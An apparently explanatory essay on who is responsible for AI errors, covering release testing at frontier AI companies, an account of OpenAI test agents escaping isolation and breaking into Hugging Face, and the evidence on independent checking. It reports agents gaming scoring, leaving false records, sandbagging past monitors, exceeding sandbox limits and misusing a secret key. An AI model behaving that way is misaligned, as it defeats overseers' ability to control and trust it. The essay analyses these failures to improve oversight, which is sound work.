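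Researchers make many judgements that could turn out wrong, and the possible mistakes have different consequences. In one of Douglas's examples, pathologists examined slides of rat livers for tumours to study whether dioxin causes cancer. Counting borderline slides as showing tumours could lead to needless regulation, while dismissing them could leave people exposed to a dangerous chemical.

The university group makes choices of this kind too. Suppose the people who wrote the answers for its test set disagreed about one document in twenty. Dropping those documents would raise the group's reported accuracy, but they may be the ones most like a nurse's hurried notes, and a software firm that reads the paper will not know how the method handled them. Someone should consider what would happen if the higher figure misled the firm.

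If researchers refuse to weigh the consequences of error, someone else has to do it for them. That person would need the authority to overrule the researchers and would have to follow the project closely, because most of the choices would no longer be visible in the finished paper. Douglas thinks most scientists would rather weigh the consequences themselves than accept this oversight. Pre-publication review is a much lighter form of oversight, since it usually begins after the researchers have made their choices.

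The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had objected to earlier versions of this argument, saying that scientists need only report how probable a hypothesis is and can leave the decisions to others. This works fairly well for a single choice. The university group, for example, could publish its accuracy both with and without the disputed documents. But a project may involve hundreds of such choices, and no paper could report them all.

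Douglas's standard also covers only what researchers could reasonably foresee, so it would not require the university group to know which abbreviations one hospital's nurses use. Because this argument is about mistakes, it gives less guidance on what researchers owe when someone uses a correct result to do harm.

### Many hands

Even if every researcher accepted Douglas's argument, it could still be hard to tell who was at fault after an accident. Dennis Thompson, a political theorist, wrote about "the problem of many hands" in government, and Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She discusses the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The causes included software errors, missing hardware safeguards, inadequate testing and unhelpful error messages. Many people contributed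 to these problems, and no single decision explained the accidents.

Nissenbaum argues that more than one person can be accountable for the same harm, and she wants clearer standards of care so that people know in advance what they must answer for. She also describes obstacles to accountability, such as blaming the computer and treating bugs as inevitable. Machine learning makes the excuse about bugs easier to use because people expect a model to make some errors. *What's my role?* (2024) cites Cooper's warning that people can use the inevitability of such errors to escape responsibility.

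When organisations keep few records, each can plausibly blame another. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls this a "nobody's fault" environment. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how the same thing can happen inside one company, when a responsibility is shared among so many teams and levels of management that no one can be identified as answerable.

Sometimes nobody in the chain knew of the danger. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that suppliers may withhold information, probably for commercial reasons, or may not realise that they have created a risk. A risk can also arise only when components are combined. The triage model might work well on complete notes, and the software firm might shorten long notes to save money after checking that the shortened ones still read well. The tool could then lose the line about chest pain, even though each part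 had passed its own test.

Some remedies keep the division of labour. Thompson proposed creating additional bodies with a duty of oversight and giving conflicting responsibilities to different organisations. Widder and Nafus suggest a model card that travels with the model, with everyone who handles the model adding what they know. Customers could also routinely ask suppliers where the training data came from. A more radical option is to give up general-purpose components and build software together with the people who will use it. One such project, an intake form for community health workers, took 19 months of weekly meetings and another six months of fortnightly meetings. A company with thousands of customers could hardly work this way for each of them. Widder and Nafus present these as possible futures and have not measured whether any of them reduces harm.

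### Bridges, methods and trained models

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares AI with bridge building. Civil engineers have no separate speciality for bridges that stay up, because staying up is part of what they mean by a bridge. Russell thinks safety should likewise be part of designing an AI system. This implies that a researcher who leaves safety entirely to a safety team is not doing the whole job.

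The comparison fits a trained model better than it fits a general method. A company that sells access to a model supplies something other people will rely on, as drivers rely on a bridge, although the company knows much less about how the model will be used than a bridge designer knows about the load a bridge will carry. The university group is more like a metallurgist who develops a new alloy. They should measure the alloy's strength honestly and report the temperature at which it becomes brittle, but they don't have to inspect every bridge made from it.

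*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, but the regulated user would keep primary responsibility. If researchers are judged this way, the arguments apply differently to a method than to a model.

| Argument | General method in a paper | Trained model ready for use |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers cannot foresee the uses | Usually holds, unless the method has an obvious harmful use | Holds for unusual uses, but the developer can test the common ones |
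| Researchers cannot control the uses | Largely holds after publication | Weak while the developer runs the model and can restrict or withdraw it |
| Someone else would publish | Often plausible when several groups work on the same problem | Weaker when few organisations can afford the training, and no excuse for skipping tests |
| Researchers must weigh the consequences of error (Douglas) | Applies to the test and to the limits stated in the paper | Applies also to foreseeable errors in use |
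| Safety is part of the design (Russell) | Applies loosely, because there is no finished design | Applies well |

A developer that lets anyone download a model loses most of its control over the model after release, so the checks before release matter more. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, suggests that policymakers consider how a system is released when they decide who should deal with its harms. It also points out that responsibility is harder to allocate when a single model has many uses.

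Researchers at a frontier company may both test a new AI system and share responsibility for it. They are well placed to foresee the system's errors, but an individual researcher may have no power to delay a release. That researcher can still be responsible for reporting a fault to the people who have that power, and those people can be responsible for acting on the report.

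## Testing inside the companies that build frontier models

The AI company in the triage example tests its model before the medical software firm can buy access. Unlike the university group, the company will run the model itself and charge for it, so it has the means and a commercial reason to look for faults. The largest AI companies now also test whether a model could help someone make a weapon, break into computers, or get around the controls its developers put on it.

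### From training to a danger rating

After a frontier model has learned from text, it goes through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and rewards for success make the successful behaviour more likely. During this stage, the training team saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and tests them to see whether the model is improving and whether anything has gone wrong.

One common fault is reward hacking, in which the model earns the reward without doing the task as intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a model that had to recreate a piece of software without access to the original. The model found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI discovered this only during a later investigation, after training had reinforced the behaviour.

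A company's employees often use a new model before customers do. Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI has required models in its Astra family to pass tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers and users intend) before employees can use them widely as coding assistants.

Specialist teams then test for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates three of these: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and high-stakes misalignment, in which a model seriously violates its developers' intentions.

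In biology, OpenAI rates a model "High" if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat, and "Critical" if it could help an expert create a new and highly dangerous one, or do all the work itself. One of the four tests for High has 322 questions about virology experiments that went wrong. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent. OpenAI set its warning level at 31 per cent, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 55.8 per cent.

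Another test has 60 questions about practical knowledge that people normally gain only in a laboratory. Astra scored 63.3 per cent, below the warning level of 80 per cent, but it refused to answer many questions. Because a refusal can hide knowledge, OpenAI also calculated the score with every refusal counted as correct, which gave 90 per cent. Astra passed the warning level on three of the four tests, so OpenAI treats it as High. It stayed below the Critical level on all four tests for that rating. In cybersecurity, however, Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach Critical.

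Red-teamers try to make the model misbehave. At OpenAI, many of these attackers are now AI models that write prompts designed to get past the tested model's refusals. In one set of tests, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so they served the same purpose as held-out data.

Most of these tests examine the model on its own. Customers get a system with filters, monitoring and limits on what each user may do, and the company has to test these safeguards separately. The safeguards can greatly change what people receive. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms, of which Fable, the one for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

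### Who can stop a release

Employees prepare the evidence, but senior executives usually decide whether to release the model. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of employees reviews the results and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or their delegate then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Under Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision and informed the board and a separate trust that appoints some board members. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework left approval to an internal governance body and gave less detail about its members.

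Companies revise these documents often, so titles and powers may have changed since. None of the three versions required consent from anyone outside the company and its board. A tester who found a serious fault could recommend a delay but not order one.

Other employees may get a chance to object. Anthropic removed some passages from the public version of its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. It made those passages available to an internal Stress-Testing Team and to its technical employees more broadly, and promised them to some outside reviewers. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator thezvi agreed with releasing the model but thought Anthropic's process was breaking down and might not lead to the right decision about the next one.

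Companies sometimes rely on an earlier model's assessment when they assess a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases its case for safety partly on the model being no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. This saves work, but a mistake in the earlier assessment would carry over to the later one.

The company publishes the system card at or near release, and may correct it afterwards. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September. Six days later it expanded a warning that a test without failures does not prove the model reliable in other settings. On 22 September it changed Astra's scores on health questions because it had set up the earlier tests wrongly. If the medical software firm had chosen Astra in the first fortnight, it would have relied on the wrong figures.

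### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. OpenAI ran the test itself, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a security flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that protect its public products to measure the models' full ability. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra.

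OpenAI was also responsible for containing the agents. Each agent was supposed to work alone on an isolated virtual computer with no internet access, but they could all fetch software from a shared internal service. They used it to leave messages for one another and eventually to reach the internet. The agents then broke into Hugging Face using previously unknown software flaws and login credentials that people had left exposed online. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code collections.

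| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | An OpenAI team noticed both |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network during an ExploitGym run | Responders traced an alert to the test, and on-call staff advised that it did not need to stop |
| 4 to 7 July | Overloaded the shared service | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service, blocked the known routes and let testing resume |
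| 8 to 13 July | Set up a new message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the break-in |
| 16 and 17 July | Continued to attack OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced a breach, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data were affected |
| 19 and 20 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI investigated a new alert, stopped the test and connected its agents with the breach |

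OpenAI told the public on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on others. One team at OpenAI had seen the message board in May, and responders had linked it to the test in June, yet those leading the July response did not know about the board or understand its importance. Nahar and colleagues described similar failures between data scientists and engineers, and this one happened at one of the best-funded AI companies.

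The design of the test also contributed to the incident. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before, and some of those may have had no solution. The 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and the more effort OpenAI allowed them, the riskier some of their methods became.

OpenAI asked two outside organisations to examine how the agents had behaved: METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI made none that mattered to their conclusions.

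They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board to help one another cheat, and that about 700 had joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within about four hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task without solving it. But some had read the paper about ExploitGym and reasoned that the scoring program would reject an answer obtained by cheating. Agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it. In fact, OpenAI's version of the scoring checked only the answer, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

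OpenAI's account puts more emphasis on the search for solutions online, though it also describes the mistake about scoring. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because hiding the solutions better would not have stopped agents that already had the answers and were looking for how OpenAI would grade them.

In more than 7 per cent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they received, the investigators also found false records of what the agents had done. All the examples they saw were easy to spot, and the agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. Still, false records are a problem for any company that relies on records of this kind to check its models.

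METR and Redwood took no payment, but they did not choose the questions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited their inquiry to events between 7 and 13 July. That left out the decision of 27 June. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage and the company's own investigation. CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI had engaged, helped to check the technical findings. Outsiders have to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of why the staff let the test continue.

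The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's proposal that companies log all such incidents and that independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. Anthropic later searched 141,006 of its test runs and found three in which its models had reached other organisations' systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* links these three cases to a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner.

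OpenAI has since isolated its tests more strictly and now monitors every Astra run that uses tools, including runs during training and tests. The monitoring system alerts employees who can stop a run. The company also delayed some training.

### Who tested GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI and outside organisations both tested Astra in September. The outside testers included Gray Swan, which tests how well AI systems resist attack, and Apollo Research, which looks for deception by models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both Astra's behaviour and how easily people could monitor it. The table shows selected results from the system card. It gives outsiders more prominence than the card does because it omits many of OpenAI's tests.

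| What the test measured | Who ran it | Astra's result (GPT-5.6 Sol's in brackets) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of answers for clinicians, out of 100 | OpenAI | 64.7 (60.5) |
| Virology questions answered correctly | OpenAI, with questions from SecureBio | 55.8% |
| Resistance to instructions hidden in outside material | OpenAI | 99.79%, up from 96.23% |
| Chance that such an attack works at least once in 15 attempts | Gray Swan | 8.5% (27.0%) |
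| Attempts to get round a refusal by a supervising model | OpenAI | 0% (5%) |
| Attempts to get round a warning or barrier | OpenAI | 19% (64%) |
| Attacks on a planted target outside the task | OpenAI | 0% (55.4%) |
| Serious misbehaviour in 54,218 repeated coding tasks | OpenAI | 34 flags (73 flags) |
| Attacks on outside targets in simulated security tests | UK AISI | 60 of 499 runs, or 2 of 500 with internet use more clearly forbidden |
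| Sabotage of simulated safety research | UK AISI | None found |
| False data labels in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 17 of 10,000 runs (36 of 100) |
| Length of maths problem solved half the time without written reasoning | UK AISI | 30.9 minutes (3.6 minutes) |

The two results for hidden instructions are closer than they look, because OpenAI measured how often a single attack failed, while Gray Swan estimated how often at least one of 15 attempts would work. If each attempt had the same independent 0.21 per cent chance of success, at least one of 15 would work about 3 per cent of the time. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from Gray Swan's choice of attacks. The figure for repeated attempts matters more to the medical software firm, because an attacker who fails once can try again.

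Outsiders can also contribute to tests that the company runs. For example, SecureBio supplied the virology questions, but OpenAI gave them to the model and set the warning level. Such help is easy to overlook. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic added a note that an outside body, CAIS, had contributed to one of its weapons-related tests.

### What insiders have

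A company's employees know what went into a model's training, so they can tell whether a test might have been included. OpenAI wrote the tests about warnings and supervisors' refusals after Astra had finished training. AISI could not be as sure that its mathematics problems were new to Astra, and warned that the model's result might be too high because some of them might have been in its training data.

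Employees can also use the checkpoints to find out when a problem began. Astra is much better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI found that this ability grew during reinforcement learning and is investigating why. An outsider with only the finished model could measure the ability but would have no record of how it developed.

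OpenAI also has records of real use. It tested Astra on conversations in which ChatGPT users had reported factual errors, and on past coding tasks from its own employees. It can also study models it never releases, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

Outside testers had much less time. Apollo tested Astra for three days and could read large amounts of its reasoning on only two of them. Apollo had no access to Sol's reasoning, so it used an older model for part of its comparison. AISI ran out of time to test how well people could monitor Astra when it worked as an agent.

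### AI systems that check other AI systems

These tests produce more records than any team could read. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI used AI to search millions of records of what its models had done. AI models now write attacks, imitate the software that an agent uses, grade results and look for misbehaviour.

OpenAI's estimate of how Astra would behave as a coding assistant involved all but the first of these jobs. The company took 54,218 past tasks, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had Astra and Sol each produce a new ending. Another model imitated the responses of the software tools. A monitoring model then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and the flags in the table are ratings of 3 or more. In one serious case, Astra found a secret access key and used it to read messages without asking.

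OpenAI also used Sol to check whether the simulation was realistic, by giving it a real record and a simulated one and asking which was real. Sol chose the simulated record as the real one 42.6 per cent of the time, where random guessing would give 50 per cent. The simulation was therefore fairly convincing to Sol, but Astra might still notice things that Sol missed. In 9.6 per cent of the tasks, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol.

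A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo found that Astra, when reasoning at maximum effort, recognised the test in about half of the samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

The monitors can also miss sandbagging, which is when a model does badly on a test on purpose. OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this from a monitor that read its reasoning. The monitor caught fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. The first layer of the monitoring system that OpenAI uses in practice caught almost none from either model. Astra was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it sandbags without being told to. But OpenAI thinks it probably could not reliably detect a model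 that did, and the ratings for dangerous capabilities depend on the model trying its best.

Monitors did much better when they could also read the model's actions and the misbehaviour was obvious. When OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target, a monitor with the full record caught every successful attack. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside ordinary text. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI is too confident about this. The tests show that Astra did not manage it under the conditions OpenAI tried, but they do not prove that it cannot.

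Astra's less informative reasoning also makes its good results harder to interpret. OpenAI judged misbehaviour in the repeated coding tasks by reading the chain of thought, and Astra's is less likely than Sol's to include incriminating details. Some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 could therefore be because the monitor had less evidence to find. This probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because Astra also did better in tests based on its actions, such as the one with the planted target.

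An automatic reviewer is useful only where the company turns it on. In July, the agents under test were running without the one from OpenAI's coding product. OpenAI later ran that reviewer on records from the Hugging Face attack and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

### Managers, deadlines and the choice of tests

The people who train, test and sell a model all answer to the same executives. Testers can still report bad news. OpenAI's own staff found most of the weaknesses in its monitoring, and the company published them. But it also decided for itself that they were acceptable. It released Astra on the grounds that the model respects restrictions better than Sol does, and said it would not let monitoring get worse "beyond a limit" without new evidence of alignment. The card does not give the limit, so outsiders cannot tell whether a later model has crossed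 it.

Companies can shorten testing to meet a launch date. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, which relies on reporting by the *Financial Times*, lists the evaluation time as more than six months for GPT-4 in 2023 and less than a week for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. The two figures come from different kinds of source and may not count the same work. One evaluator told the newspaper that testing had been more thorough when the technology was less important. A short test can be adequate if the company prepared it in advance, but it leaves little time to investigate a surprising result.

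Companies also choose which tests to run and what to compare the results with. OpenAI is retiring two of its three older tests for Critical biology capabilities and has added three new ones that it considers more informative. It may well be right, since old tests stop being useful when every model scores highly. But a company that changes its tests can also make them easier to pass, and readers of the card cannot try the alternatives. Sol is a weak baseline in one respect, because it took part in the Hugging Face attack, so a model can be much safer than Sol and still not be safe enough.

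Two tests of almost the same behaviour gave different results for Astra. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test in which agents faced extremely hard security tasks and could cheat by attacking a planted target nearby. Astra never attacked it. AISI simulated hard security tasks in which internet access seemed to be available by accident, and Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. In some runs, it invented identities to win software developers' trust and get malicious code accepted.

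AISI's result does not prove that Astra would do this to real people. Other AI models had imitated the internet, and Astra often considered that the environment might be fake. AISI does not yet know how much this affected Astra's behaviour. A reader who had only OpenAI's test would have seen a rate of zero, but that result also has limits. The test covered only two planted services, and OpenAI warns against assuming that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

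## What a separate checker adds and what it misses

A second checker can find behaviour that the developer's tests miss, as the UK AI Security Institute's results for GPT-6 Astra show. Engineers who build aircraft and spacecraft software have relied on second checkers for decades, and computer scientists have measured how often separately written programs fail together. Two checks usually catch more faults than one, but fewer than multiplying their miss rates would suggest, because people working separately can still make the same mistakes.

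### Why builders overlook their own faults

Builders tend to test a system with the same assumptions they used to build it. Suppose an engineer at the medical software firm believes that nurses always write "chest pain" in full. She builds the triage tool to recognize that phrase and writes test notes that contain it. The tool passes, and the fault appears only when a nurse writes "CP". More testing by her would probably not have helped, because she didn't know there was any other wording to try.

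Builders also have an interest in passing, because a failed test means more work and perhaps a late launch. Many results are open to interpretation. If the tool rates a note at the third urgency level and the answer key puts it at the second, an engineer with a Friday deadline may call that close enough without being dishonest. NASA's *Software Independent Verification and Validation*, part of its software handbook, warns of conflicts of interest and unintentional bias when developers assess their own work.

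NASA requires three kinds of independence from its outside checkers:

- Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in developing the software.
- Managerial independence means that they have a separate chain of command and decide for themselves what to examine, how and when.
- Financial independence means that the developer does not control their budget.

A colleague at the next desk could give the engineer technical independence. He may know that nurses write "CP", but he has the same manager and deadline. Managerial and financial independence are meant to remove that pressure. The National Academies' *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) called for more checking when software changes were large and deadlines critical, but warned that deadlines and tight budgets can push managers to check less.

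A checker can have one kind of independence without the others. METR and Redwood Research took no part in building OpenAI's agents and took no payment for investigating the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI limited what they could investigate, so their managerial independence was incomplete by NASA's definition.

### How many faults escape two checks

Suppose two people check the triage tool and each misses 20 per cent of its faults. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 20 per cent of 20 per cent, or 4 per cent. If they tend to miss the same faults, more will escape. The chance that a fault escapes both checks is

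m1 m2 + r √(m1(1−m1) m2(1−m2))

where m1 and m2 are the chances that each check misses it, and r is the correlation of their misses. The correlation is 0 if the misses are unrelated and, for two equally good checks, 1 if they miss exactly the same faults. The first part of the formula is the simple multiplication. The second part is the covariance, the extra chance of a joint miss that comes from the correlation. It equals r times the standard deviations of the two checks' misses, and the standard deviation of a yes-or-no event with probability m is √(m(1−m)).

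If both chances are 0.2, each standard deviation is 0.4, so the second part is 0.16 times r. If r is 0.5, this adds 8 percentage points, and 12 per cent of faults escape instead of 4 per cent. If r is 1, 20 per cent escape, so the second check adds nothing.

Checkers that never talk to each other can still have correlated misses. Suppose half the faults are so obvious that neither checker misses them, and each checker independently has a 40 per cent chance of missing any of the others. Each checker still misses 20 per cent overall. But both miss 16 per cent of the hard faults, which is 8 per cent of all faults, twice the 4 per cent you would get by multiplying their overall miss rates. In the formula, r is 0.25, entirely because some faults are harder to find than others.

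A less skilled checker can be the better choice if their misses are different. If an outsider misses half of all faults, but their misses are uncorrelated with those of the first check, 10 per cent of faults would escape both checks. With a colleague who misses only 20 per cent but has a correlation of 0.5, 12 per cent would escape. Even a correlation of 0.2 would remove the outsider's advantage, because 14 per cent would then escape. This correlation is hard to measure in practice because nobody has a list of the faults that both checks missed.

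### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

John Knight and Nancy Leveson could measure joint failures because they had a trusted program to compare the others with. They were studying N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a version of a program from the same specification. The versions run together, and the system uses the majority answer. Supporters expected this to make software much more reliable because they assumed the versions would fail independently.

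*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version of the same program. The program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each version had to pass 200 random test cases before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million new cases and compared the answers with those of a trusted program.

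Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer more than 99 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. Based on their individual failure rates, this would have happened about 127 times if they had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some programs written on opposite sides of the country failed on the same cases. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one Irvine program failed 936 times, including on all 323 cases that the Virginia program failed. By chance, they would probably have shared no failures. The correlation between their failures was 0.59. This was the closest match between programs from the two universities, and most such pairs never failed on the same case.

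The shared faults tended to be subtle. To decide whether three points lay on a straight line, some students checked whether the angle between them was zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds its numbers. Even the most experienced real-time programmer had several faults in common with others. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

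The experiment did not test one likely source of shared faults, an error in the specification given to every student, because Knight and Leveson had corrected the specification after an earlier experiment. If the triage tool's specification omits elderly patients with no fever, any number of checkers could test the tool against that specification and pass it.

### The dispute over the experiment

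Algirdas Avizienis, a leading supporter of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three of his former students rejected the result. They argued that Knight and Leveson had used a casual process, a small problem and too little testing, and that properly managed teams would have removed most of the faults. In UCLA's own experiment with six programs, the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these were identical.

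In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that UCLA had counted identical faults, but different faults can also make programs fail on the same input, which is what matters. They found no sign that UCLA had tested for independence. They also pointed out that UCLA's 64-page specification had prescribed algorithms and data structures, so the UCLA programs had little chance to differ. Their own programs had been at least as reliable as those in the earlier UCLA experiments that reported failure rates.

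Their strongest support came from a separate NASA experiment, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Four universities produced 20 programs, which did not fail independently either. One of the critics, John Kelly, was on the research team.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, separately written programs failed in about 700 cases per million on average, while groups of three that voted on the answer failed in about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed in about one case per million. In NASA's experiment, the rate fell from 6,000 per million to 200. Separate work therefore greatly reduced failures in both experiments, but a safety calculation that assumed independence would have been far too optimistic.

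Managing the teams better may not solve the problem. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) modeled why different faults cause failures on the same input, and concluded that small changes in how teams develop software would do little to prevent these shared failures. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, argues that experiments cannot justify assuming that programs fail independently at extremely high levels of reliability. Aviation, for example, aims for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years.

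These experiments used small programs written by students, so the exact figures do not carry over to AI. But according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software research blog The Shape of Code, language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are again experimenting with writing many versions. If one model writes every version, or checks the work of a closely related model, there is an obvious risk of shared faults.

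### Aviation, spaceflight and banking

Industries with long experience of second checks do not agree on how separate the checker must be.

| Field | Who does the separate check | Where it applies | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft software, under the DO-178C standard | Someone other than the author of the item | Selected objectives, with more of them for more dangerous failures | One accepted route to approval, which a company must follow fully if it chooses it |
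| NASA | An organisation with technical, managerial and financial independence | Human spaceflight, projects costing over $1 billion and some others | Required unless the project gets a waiver |
| US banks | Experts with enough independence, skill and influence to change the model | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Guidance only |

In aviation, the amount of separate checking depends on how much harm a failure could do. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for aviation software, lists 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and 33 of them require a separate checker. For software whose failure would have only minor effects, it lists 26 objectives, and five of them require a separate checker. The checker can work for the same company as the author.

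Regulators allow alternatives to the DO-178 software standard. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts the standard as one way to meet US safety rules. Its European counterpart, EASA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), allows an alternative only if it is equally safe and the agency approves it.

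NASA has the strictest separation of the three. Its current software rules (NASA, 2022), in force until March 2027, cover the projects in the table. A dedicated NASA facility does the checking unless the agency approves another provider, and the provider cannot belong to a company associated with the developer. A qualifying project that gets no central funding for this checking must pay for it or ask for a waiver.

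US bank regulators are now more flexible. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies in April, replaced guidance from 2011. It calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. But the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than the bank's organisational structure, so a validator could work in the same bank as the model's developers if the bank manages the conflict of interest. A bank would normally validate a model before first using it, but can use it sooner, with extra controls, if the need is urgent. The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing, so banks have to decide how to check a language model.

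OpenAI's specialist testers could count as independent under the aviation standard if they had not built what they were checking. They would still fail NASA's test of independence, because they report to the same executives as the people who train the model.

None of these arrangements fits AI exactly. In the Microsoft podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Sullivan and Craig Deckard discuss a workshop where the company compared testing in eight other fields. Experts in fields where the technology has a specific use, such as civil aviation, could define unacceptable risks fairly quickly. Experts in genome editing and nanoscience found it harder because the risk depends on what people do with the technology. The same is true of a general-purpose AI model, so someone has to test both the model and the product that uses it.

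### Evidence that separation works

The evidence that a second check finds faults is much stronger than the evidence that the checker has to work for a separate organisation. NASA says that reviewers with new methods, tools and perspectives found serious problems in the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station long after both entered use, even though some of the agency's best engineers had worked on them. This is NASA's own account of a programme it runs, and it doesn't show how many of those problems another internal team would have found. NASA also attributes earlier failures, such as the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, largely to software problems and a lack of comprehensive independent validation. This is weak evidence too, because investigators can usually think of a check that would have prevented an accident.

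A better study would randomly assign similar projects to internal or external checkers and count the serious faults each group missed. The re-tests of medical models come closest to separating the effect of new testers from the effect of new data, and most of the drop in accuracy seems to have come from new patients. This suggests that an outsider who reruns the developer's test on the same data will add less than one who brings different cases.

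Some faults also remain after more testing. In their reply to critics, Knight and Leveson describe an experiment by Shimeall and Leveson with eight versions of a program. Extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made several versions fail together. A plausible reason is that the people who write the tests share the programmers' misconceptions.

### Two testers and one model

The results for GPT-6 Astra include two cases where OpenAI and an outside tester measured similar behaviour, and a benchmark that one outside organisation ran in two ways.

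| What the test measured | OpenAI's figure | Outside figure | Main difference in setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of instructions hidden in outside material | 0.21% of attacks | 8.5% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts (Gray Swan) | One attempt or 15, and a different choice of attacks |
| Attacks on targets outside the task | 0% | 12% of runs (UK AI Security Institute) | A planted target nearby, or apparent accidental access to the internet |
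| Score on ARC-AGI-3 | None compared here | 62.7% and 99.9% (both ARC Prize) | Standard software, or software with features that OpenAI designed |

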